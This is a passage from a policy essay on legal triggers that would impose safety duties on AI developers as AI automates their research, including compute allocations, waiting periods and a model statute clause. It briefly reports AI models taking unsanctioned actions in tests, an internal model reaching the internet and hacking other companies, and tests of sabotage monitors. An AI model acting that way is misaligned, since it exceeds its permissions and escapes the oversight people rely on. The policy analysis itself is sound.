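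A lower tier set at a slope ratio of 1.5 would have given more warning. The private version of the August report already had a central estimate just below 2, so the tier would have been triggered by 14 August, 88 days before the determination. Someone relying only on public documents would have seen a figure of at least 1.5 in September.

Officials may also treat the lower tier as a substitute for the higher one, since ordering another inspection is easier than issuing an order that covers a fifth of a company's computing power. A statute could prevent this by requiring officials to decide, within a fixed time after the early warning, whether to impose the heavy duties. WHO's delay over Ebola, when it had no intermediate level of alert, is a reason to have a lower tier despite this risk.

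### Forecasts and observed values

A forecast can make up for a delay. If a duty takes six months to impose, a rule that uses only observed values doesn't account for how far the developer will have automated its research by then. Anthropic's policy rightly counts what the company expects, and without that clause the company might not have made its determination in November.

However, forecasts are easier to manipulate than records. A developer that wants to avoid a duty can forecast slow progress, and nobody can prove the forecast wrong until later. Honest forecasts can also be badly wrong, as Greenblatt's was.

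A law could reduce both problems by having developers file their forecasts in advance. Each quarter, a developer would give the regulator a range for its index and its share of AI-led work six months ahead, set so that each result has a 5% chance of being above its range. The outside checker would make a separate forecast from the same data. This is feasible, because Anthropic showed METR its forecasts for a future model. If the forecasts were honest and their errors independent, the chance of two results in a row above the range would be 1 in 400. If that happened, the regulator could use the checker's forecast instead of the developer's.

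Forecasts suit the early-warning tier, where a mistake leads only to an inspection. The heavy duties should normally apply only after observed values confirm the forecast. An exception would be useful when the checker and the developer both expect the developer to pass the binding threshold before the duties could take effect. The duties could then start on the forecast alone and lapse after two quarters if observed values did not confirm it.

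### Making the developer rebut a presumption

The law also has to decide who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Normally the regulator would have to prove that the developer had crossed the threshold. Under a presumption, the developer would count as having crossed it once some simpler evidence existed, unless it proved otherwise within, say, 30 days.

The case for a presumption is that the developer has nearly all the evidence. If the regulator must prove its case, missing records and late answers help the developer. A presumption reverses this, so a developer that is below the threshold has a reason to produce its records quickly.

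Anthropic's draft bill takes nearly the opposite approach. According to Báo Gia Lai, it would let the government intervene only over a foreseeable and imminent danger that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal body could do so on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that this seems to create an enormously high bar.

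A high bar is easier to defend for suspending a model than for moving computing power to safety research. The bill's test of imminent danger to 50 people would be useless as a research-automation trigger, because faster research does not injure anyone by itself. By the time a regulator could show such a danger, the opportunity to act early would be gone.

A developer could sometimes rebut the presumption. With a threshold of 2, Anthropic could probably have done so in July, when most of the relevant researchers at METR and at the company leaned towards "no". With a threshold of 1.5, it would have struggled to do so in October, because METR's whole interval was at 1.5 or above. A developer could give the regulator its reasons in private, without publishing its methods.

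The presumption would be unfair to a developer that could not produce the evidence. A company that never recorded how its staff worked before AI can't reconstruct that baseline afterwards. The duty to keep records would therefore have to begin before even the early-warning threshold, while AI's share of the work is still close to zero. The largest developers are already past that point, so a regulator would have to accept a baseline pieced together from older logs and models.

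## Choosing the duties that follow when the trigger fires

A presumption that a developer has crossed a threshold is easier to defend if the resulting duty is light and easy to reverse. The companies' frameworks mostly attach mild duties to their research thresholds. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, OpenAI has classed its GPT-6.2 Astra model as High for self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, that level calls for stronger security, but not for moving resources to safety research or slowing work on the next model.

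A law could choose among six duties, which the table lists roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Duty | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The company is a frontier developer | Staff time, and a risk of leaks |
| Closer outside access | The developer has reached an early-warning threshold | About $275,000 for an inspection like METR's, plus staff time |
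| Human approval of research decisions | Agents have permission to make major decisions alone | Hours or days of delay per decision |
| Safety allocation | Measured acceleration, with AI probably the main cause | $400 million of computing a quarter, for a fifth of an $8 billion annual budget |
| Waiting period | The same, plus a new model much more capable than the last | Weeks of lost research |
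| Block on training or internal deployment | A particular model has passed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Months of lost work |

A duty that costs little can be harder to reverse than an expensive one. Disclosing information costs a developer less than moving chips to safety research, but the chips can be moved back within days, while a trade secret leaked through disclosure can't be made secret again.

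A requirement for human approval can apply before anyone has estimated acceleration, because a checker can read the agents' permissions directly. If a developer starts 30 large training runs a quarter and three people spend a day reviewing each one, the reviews take 90 person-days a quarter, which is less than two full-time jobs.

Blocking a model requires evidence that the model itself is dangerous. Fast AI progress doesn't show this, so even certainty that the pace had tripled would not justify a block.

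### Safety allocation: a share of what?

If half of a developer's computing power serves customers and the rest goes to research, 20% of the total equals 40% of research computing. A rule reserving 20% of research computing for safety work would therefore require half as much as one reserving 20% of the total. Safety work at Anthropic received about 6% of research computing in the July week for which the company published figures, so a 20% rule on research computing would more than triple that share.

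OpenAI once made a voluntary pledge of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20%. The team depended on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

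The wording of the pledge was part of the problem. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The phrase "secured to date" also meant that the pledge would shrink as a share of the company's chips as the company added more. Suppose a company has 100 chips when it makes such a pledge, and its total triples each year. If it sets aside the same 20 chips for safety throughout, safety's share falls from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth (20 of 2,700).

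OpenAI had also said it expected many other teams to contribute, so one team's share doesn't show how much the whole company devoted to the problem. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. A statute could avoid these disputes by requiring a share of current computing power every quarter and giving less credit for older chips.

The law should also set a minimum for staff, because computing power is of little use without people to direct it. The Superalignment team had about 25 members at the end. If a developer with an $8 billion computing budget gave such a team a fifth of it, each member would have $64 million of computing a year. Companies can reassign people when they want to. Anthropic has moved dozens of staff from training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI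 model training by six weeks*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. But much of this effort went to securing the companies' own systems, which lawmakers might not want to count as safety research.

A third option is to require AI agents to spend a set share of their running time on safety research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites an Anthropic experiment in which AI proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time (five to seven days) improved it by 23%.

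That result is encouraging, but it compares AI with only two people on one problem where progress could be scored. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. AI may therefore be better at fixing a known fault that researchers can test for than at finding faults nobody has described. If the law let developers count agents' hours towards the staff minimum, they could replace scarce human judgement with cheap automated experiments.

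Nobody knows how large a share of its computing power a developer should have to spend on safety research. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. But a developer may run out of good safety experiments before it has used a third, or even a fifth, of its computing power. The law could let it meet the rest of the quota by giving computing power to outside safety researchers, so that it has no reason to run pointless experiments.

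### Who decides what counts as safety

If the developer decides what counts as safety research, it can meet the duty by relabelling work it already does. A regulator could instead publish categories, such as monitoring, alignment and protection against sabotage, and have the outside checker apply them. The developer would register each project before it starts and state the safety question it should answer.

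For borderline projects, a useful test is whether the developer will share the results with its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for building AI carefully partly because other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. A company that wants to keep a technique secret probably expects it to bring a commercial advantage. Security work would need an exception, because publishing it could help attackers.

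An auditor could check the total by sampling. Suppose a developer reports that 20% of its computing went to safety. The auditor randomly picks 100 of the chip-hours reported as safety work, traces each to its project and finds that 15 went to capability research. The best estimate of the true share is 17%, and allowing for sampling error gives a range of about 15.6% to 18.4%. The developer would miss the 20% requirement even at the top of that range.

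### The Institute for Progress's plan

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress found "pacing" too vague and proposed a definition under which experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once research passed a threshold, incentives would move computing power and staff from it to safer uses.

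Those uses include making models safer and strengthening society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses. But they also include what the institute calls diffusion, which means running existing models for more users and building new applications. A developer could therefore comply by switching a tenth of its chips from running agents that design the next model to serving customers.

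The plan costs companies less than a safety allocation because customers pay. It would slow the riskiest work but might not produce more safety research, and companies could later spend the extra revenue on chips for the next model. A law could require at least half of the resources to go to safety or defence.

The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to write guidelines on dividing resources between capability and safety, and doesn't propose a fixed share itself. The guidelines would include how to move researchers and chips while keeping companies commercially viable. Passing a threshold would only lead officials to consider a reallocation, and the institute says it is not arguing that current automation justifies one.

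Its criteria for near-term policies are also a good test for the six duties. A policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worthwhile or impose little burden even if the risks never appear. It should avoid penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Safety allocation does fairly well, because the research would be useful even if progress slowed. A waiting period does worse if the danger turns out to be small, and the power to block a model is the easiest to misuse.

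### How much a waiting period delays

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, safety work can start as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use, Business Today reports. Amodei proposes that the law set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. According to Diario TI, safety work would again be exempt, and Amodei admits that his company's 14 days are far shorter.

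A wait of W days would delay the next model by less than W days, because researchers could keep using the old model. If research with the old model runs at a fraction s of the speed it would with the new one, the delay is W × (1 − s) days. The table uses an assumed value of one half for s.

| Waiting period | Growth in task horizons over that time, if they double every four months | Delay to the next model |
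|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8% | 7 days |
| 60 days | 41% | 30 days |
| 90 days | 67% | 45 days |

Suppose a developer normally finishes a model every 120 days and each one doubles the task horizon. A 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from four months to about five and a half. If the new model made research only 10% faster, the same wait would delay its successor by about eight days. A waiting period therefore causes only a short delay after a small improvement and a much longer one after a large improvement, when people most need time to study the model.

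### What people could learn in that time

A METR capability evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so 14 days leaves little time to act on the results. METR's review of one chapter of Anthropic's August report appeared 67 days after the report, and its investigation of acceleration took eleven weeks. Both would fit within 90 days but not 60.

A small number of test runs can reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, mostly by Claude Mythos 5, according to Freedom Bunker. With 122 runs, testers have a 71% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, but only about a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs in one run in 10,000. They would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault.

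A developer could do that many runs in a few days with enough chips, but people would still have to work out what the results mean. In August, Anthropic's staff reviewed about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, they would review 100 in 14 days and about 640 in 90. A longer wait helps little if nobody is assigned to use the time, so the law should specify the tests the developer must finish and the questions it must answer.

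The time needed may also grow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has warned that reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their computation without writing it down. That is a reason to let an agency extend the wait, but the agency should have to name the unanswered question.

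The words "much more capable" leave a loophole, because a developer could release a series of small improvements, none of which qualifies on its own. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would close the loophole. The law should also cover unfinished versions of a model and training data that the model generates. It should bind other frontier developers that buy access to the model, since a rival could otherwise start using the model for research before the company that made it.

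### Making safety keep pace with capability

Amodei's broadest proposal would stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and his essay doesn't specify them.

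OpenAI made a similar proposal, in which developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a simpler rule, in which developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

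A yearly limit would slow careful and careless developers equally. Amodei's approach would reward a developer that makes its models safer, but it needs a measure of safety, and no safety index exists to compare with a capability index. The best substitute is probably a specific test for each threshold. For example, a developer might have to show that its monitors catch at least 99% of planted sabotage attempts. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer would need to run about 300 attempts and have the monitors catch every one. Even then, a model might find a kind of sabotage that the testers had not thought of.

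Such a rule requires the developer to show that its safeguards work, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that a model will cause harm. Because this burden is heavy, it should apply only above a capability threshold that few models reach.

### The debate over slowing down

Any of the heavier duties could delay useful discoveries. Amodei went into AI hoping it would speed up medical research, and he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Hospitals could use a new model straight away during a waiting period, because it restricts only work on future frontier models. But it would delay those models and any treatments they might help to find. The Institute for Progress replies that the alternative may be worse, because a frightened public could demand something cruder, such as a ban on new AI data centres.

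Foreign competition is a harder problem. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The Institute for Progress accepts that enforcing limits only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage, and estimates that Chinese and open-weight models have lagged the frontier by around eight months.

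If a delay added 45 days to the time between American models, and Chinese developers released a model every 120 days, as American developers did before the delay, the Chinese developers would close an eight-month gap in about two years and five months. That leaves a little time to negotiate an agreement with China. The gap might last longer if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, or if export controls limit their supply of chips. An agreement would need ways to check how each side uses its chips, and the institute says that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for this.

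Critics also say the rules would protect the companies asking for them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that if only the richest laboratories can afford to comply with rules, those laboratories get to write them and keep others out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar point about how much testing, evaluators and delays would cost a company still trying to reach the frontier. Another critic, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accuses Anthropic of wanting its competitors to wait so that it can catch up.

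The cost of a safety allocation rises with a company's computing budget, but inspections cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so the levy that pays for them should fall mainly on the largest companies. A waiting period might help challengers, because the leader has to wait first. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei wrote at length about keeping AI under control and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. That complaint is harder to answer, but duties that start and end automatically give those officials less power than an open-ended right to block models.

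Outsiders also can't tell whether a company has slowed down. In November, Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledges it will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

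A law should not require a company to start later than it had planned, because the company controls the plan. A ban on using a particular model for capability research is much easier to check. An embedded evaluator could use the logs to list every job that used the model during the ban.

Other critics think all of this is far too little. Zvi Mowshowitz considers even the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate". He notes that Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe AI can't be built safely, but doesn't explain why he believes it can, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company took part.

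A 90-day waiting period seems too short to meet Amodei's own goal. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If each wait gains 45 days, gaining one year would take about eight models, or more than three and a half years. If models reach critical capabilities sooner than that, only longer waits or a block could gain the year he wants.

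### How each duty should end

Under the hypothetical 40% rule, the safety allocation ends once AI's share of research has stayed below 40% for a year. That may never happen, because a developer has little reason to give the work back to people. The allocation should instead shrink as safety improves. A developer might have to allocate 20% to safety at first, 15% after passing an agreed set of safety tests and 10% after passing a harder set. OpenAI's proposal also allows limits to loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.

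A company should keep reporting for as long as it remains a frontier developer, although the regulator could stop requiring records that are no longer informative. Extra outside access could end after four quarters below the early-warning threshold. The requirement for human approval should end for one kind of decision at a time, once tests show that agents make that decision reliably and that people can still detect and reverse a mistake.

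A waiting period should end automatically unless the agency has extended it. After two extensions, the agency should have to meet the standard of evidence for a block or let the developer use the model. A block should end when the developer passes the test it failed, and the agency should have to decide within, say, 30 days of receiving the new results.

The duties will also need revision. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that research alone could take decades to produce a mature way of managing AI risks. He wants companies to try early versions, notice problems and keep improving them, and policymakers to make room for this. A statute could do so by setting the purpose of each duty and having the regulator review the details every year. The existing duty should stay in force until its replacement is ready, so that a developer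 can't escape it by prolonging the argument over the replacement.

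## Writing the trigger into law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all regulate frontier AI, but none of their laws changes a developer's duties based on how much of its research AI has automated. Which models each law covers depends mainly on training compute. All four laws address some risks that arise inside the company or before release, so a legislator could amend one of them instead of writing a new law.

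### What existing laws cover

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

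Faster research falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons, commits a crime unsupervised or escapes control. A developer whose AI agents did all its research could honestly report that it had found no such risk.

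SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A company that put a research-automation threshold in its framework would have to take whatever steps the framework required once the threshold was met. But the company writes the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while a fifth of an $8 billion annual computing budget is worth $400 million a quarter. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure.

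New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold but applies only if training also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Institute for Progress found that the New York and California laws apply to internally deployed models but require no disclosures specific to automated research. It adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

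Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows those of the other two states but also requires an outside audit. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) reports that developers must also send the state summaries of internal risks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The annual audits begin in 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

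The engrossed (intermediate) version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors unredacted documents, bars them from having a financial interest in the developer, and makes developers share the cost of administering the law. But auditors check only compliance with the Act, which doesn't require anyone to determine how much research AI does. Adding that requirement would probably be the easiest way to build a trigger into existing state law.

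The EU's AI Act requires developers to give regulators the kind of information that California makes them publish, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act's duties generally begin when a company places a model on the market. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding provisions, exempts models that a developer uses only for internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to a research-automation rule because developers who sign it must take into account the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

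| Law | Names automated AI research? | Covers internal use? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, in the framework and confidential summaries | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires no disclosure specific to it | Yes, in the framework | A published framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, in the framework and confidential summaries | Annual audits from 2028, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
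| EU AI Act and code of practice | Only in the code, as a source of risk | Partly, mainly for models that also reach the market | Risk assessment and safeguards, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Bills, proposals and promises

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, contains the closest thing to a research-automation trigger in a federal bill. According to the text quoted by the Institute for Progress, a developer would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The trigger would require only a report, and "unprompted" could exclude nearly everything that AI does at Anthropic now, because the tasks Claude "leads" still start from a person's request. Congress could delete "when unprompted" and replace "materially" with a number.

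The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to the news site Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The pause would not depend on measuring research automation. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for a ban on self-improving AI with criminal penalties, though in a statement rather than a bill.

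Anthropic's proposals have become stricter. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* named automated research as one of four risks that developers should have to test for, because it could amplify the other three (biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control). Under the proposal, the government could block a dangerous deployment, and fines would depend on global revenue. In an essay with the same title, Amodei compared this to how aviation regulators approve aircraft. He also wanted protections against political favouritism. Neither document specified how much automation would be too much.

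Amodei's five November principles extend the controls to internal training and use. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile Hot Air column, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and agency-set thresholds above which a model needs adequate safeguards. The waiting period would start when a developer finishes a significantly more capable model, whether or not AI had done much of the work. An agency could use research automation as one of the thresholds, but the principles don't require it to.

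Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed is the October industry draft, which would have overridden some state laws. He suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one by one. They argue that regulators don't know how to predict a model's dangers reliably, so the process could give official approval to careless companies. A trigger based on the pace of research avoids part of this problem because nobody has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous, though someone still has to judge whether the safety work that follows is adequate.

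The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public. The 14-day waiting period at his company, Anthropic, is also voluntary. Anthropic calls it "an experiment" in a passage that Häggström quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

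### A number in the statute or an agency standard

If a statute sets a numerical threshold, developers can plan around it and an agency can't quietly raise it under pressure. But a fixed number may soon cover the wrong companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models instead left the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

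Adding a test of company size is a good way to keep a low compute threshold from catching start-ups. A critic quoted by Hot Air complains that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's best models use. Anthropic's June framework does use that figure, but it would exempt any company with no more than $500 million in AI revenue and no more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

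Agency standards are easier to update than statutes but may be easier to challenge in court. After *Loper Bright* (2024), US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wrote only that duties begin when AI "substantially accelerates" research, a judge could decide what "substantially" means. A statute would reduce this risk if it fixed the ratio, the period and the deadlines, and expressly let the agency choose the benchmarks.

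SB 53 offers a model for scheduled review. Every year, a state department must consider whether the law's definitions still describe the frontier, and it must favour definitions that outsiders can verify. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. A trigger law should let the agency replace a saturated benchmark itself, but only the legislature should be able to change the threshold.

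### Who decides, and what happens during an appeal

An automatic trigger is faster than a discretionary one, but US courts are wary of letting private bodies exercise final regulatory power over other companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. So if a private assessor such as METR measures the pace of research, a public official should adopt the result. The law can still leave that official little discretion by specifying the test, setting a deadline and requiring written reasons.

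The statute should also settle the two questions raised in the MetLife case, about likely harm and the cost of the duties. It should keep the duties in force during an appeal. California's SB 53 is a narrow precedent, since it keeps a court order protecting a whistleblower in force while the developer appeals. A judge should be able to suspend a safety allocation only if the developer is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair.

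To protect confidentiality, SB 53 exempts internal risk summaries from public records requests and limits access to staff who need them. The Illinois bill lets a developer stop its auditor from copying material or taking notes. Without copies or notes, an assessor would find it very hard to recalculate an index, so a trigger law should let the assessor work with the data on secure machines at the developer's offices.

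### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Amodei says a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm the company causes. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and would let federal law displace state rules only on the specific points it covers.

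There is a reasonable case for a ceiling on one of those points, the method of measurement. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 using Anthropic's models and 1.4 using all developers' models. If two states each chose a different one of these two methods, Anthropic would meet a threshold of 1.5 in one state but not the other, on the same evidence. Congress could require one national method of measurement and still let states set a lower threshold or attach stricter duties.

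### A model clause

The clause below is written for a federal statute and covers the pace of research. A separate section could require human approval for large training runs. That requirement wouldn't depend on any estimate of acceleration.

1. This section applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The work of its affiliates and contractors counts as its own.
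2. The developer's pace ratio is the rise in its best models' capability index over the past 12 months, divided by the average yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025. Unreleased models count. The regulator chooses the index in advance.
3. The developer must estimate its pace ratio every quarter and notify the regulator within three days if any internal estimate reaches 1.5. The regulator must then appoint an independent assessor with full access to the developer's records. It may also do so on its own evidence.
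4. Within 90 days of the notice, the regulator must publish a reasoned decision. The trigger fires if the ratio is at least 1.5 and AI's research work probably accounts for at least half of the increase.
5. From 14 days after that decision, the developer must devote 10% of its research computing power to safety research if the ratio is 1.5, rising evenly to 20% if the ratio is 2 or more. The regulator updates the share every quarter.
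6. The required share halves once the developer passes the regulator's published safety tests. The duty ends when the ratio has stayed below 1.5 for four quarters.
7. The regulator need not show that harm is likely, and Congress has taken the cost of this duty into account. An appeal suspends the duty only if a court finds that the developer is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.
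8. The regulator must review the index and the safety tests every year. The existing versions apply until new ones take effect.

### The clause applied to Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's August risk report was public by 14 August, and the private version had a central estimate just below 2. If that estimate measured the pace ratio as the clause defines it, Anthropic would have had to notify the regulator by 17 August. The regulator would have had to decide by 15 November, and the duty would have begun by 29 November. METR finished its investigation on 29 October and published on 5 November, so the 90-day deadline would have been tight but achievable.

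At a ratio of 1.9, Anthropic would have had to give 18% of its research computing power to safety, three times the 6% it reported for one week in July. Anthropic declared its own threshold met on 10 November but had no comparable duty. The legal duty would have started 19 days after that declaration, with preparation beginning almost three months before the declaration.

Anthropic could have argued that the August estimate measured something else. That could have delayed notice until late September, when the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the duty would then have begun in early January. The words "any internal estimate" should therefore cover every estimate of how much AI has accelerated the company's research, however the company calculates it.

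In court, the company would probably first attack the finding on causation. METR's figure of about 80% for AI's part in the acceleration was a guess, which METR called substantially uncertain. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court said judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, but a regulator still needs evidence to support its conclusion. The regulator would have to give the court, under seal, the material that Anthropic redacted.

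The clause also doesn't say whether AI must account for half of the increase over the whole 12 months or at the end of them. AI's part was growing at Anthropic, so its average over the year could be below half even if it was about 80% by the end. Paragraph 4 should specify AI's part at the end of the period, because the duty is meant to respond to current conditions.

Opponents could also challenge the baseline. Raising it by 20%, to allow for Anthropic's late start on reasoning models, would reduce the required share to roughly 12%, but the trigger would still fire. A court couldn't reject the baseline as an agency's arbitrary choice, because Congress would have chosen it, but Congress would have to defend it politically. A developer with no models from those years would need a substitute, such as the industry average.

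The 9 November system card clearing Claude Mythos 5.2 would not have helped the company, because the clause applies to the developer's pace, not to a single model.

### What a national law cannot reach

Crowell & Moring note that the state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. But Illinois can't force a laboratory in Beijing to admit an assessor. Hot Air predicts that no Chinese company would admit Western auditors, and says Chinese laboratories released new flagship model weights nearly every month this year. Blocking sales of these models would have little effect because anyone can download them.

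Amodei wants to preserve the American lead with tighter export controls, so that American developers can be careful without falling behind. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. These might give American developers more time, but the United States wouldn't learn from them how much research Chinese companies had automated.

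An international trigger would need a different measure from the ratio in the model clause. Suppose one country's leading developer speeds up from 10 to 15 index points a year and another's from 20 to 25. The first, with a ratio of 1.5, would have to do safety work. The second, with a ratio of 1.25, would not, even though it is improving much faster. Governments would be more likely to accept a threshold set in points per year on a common index.

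They would also need proof of compliance. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has said that a global slowdown would require the leading laboratories to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed. The Institute for Progress thinks a country can enforce limits at home by threatening legal action, but that reliable international agreements would probably need better verification technology. A safety allocation is especially hard to verify because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

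Allies could start sooner. The Institute for Progress wants countries with national AI institutes to develop guidelines and verification skills together. Those countries could also agree to accept one another's assessors. Companies would need legal protection to coordinate, because rivals that agree to slow down may violate competition law. According to The Indian Express, Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

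Cooperation with China would have to begin with something smaller. Hot Air notes that China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so its government has at least recognised the problem. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline between the two countries. The two governments could also use it to tell each other when a developer crosses a threshold, which would reveal far less about the developer's methods than an inspection would.
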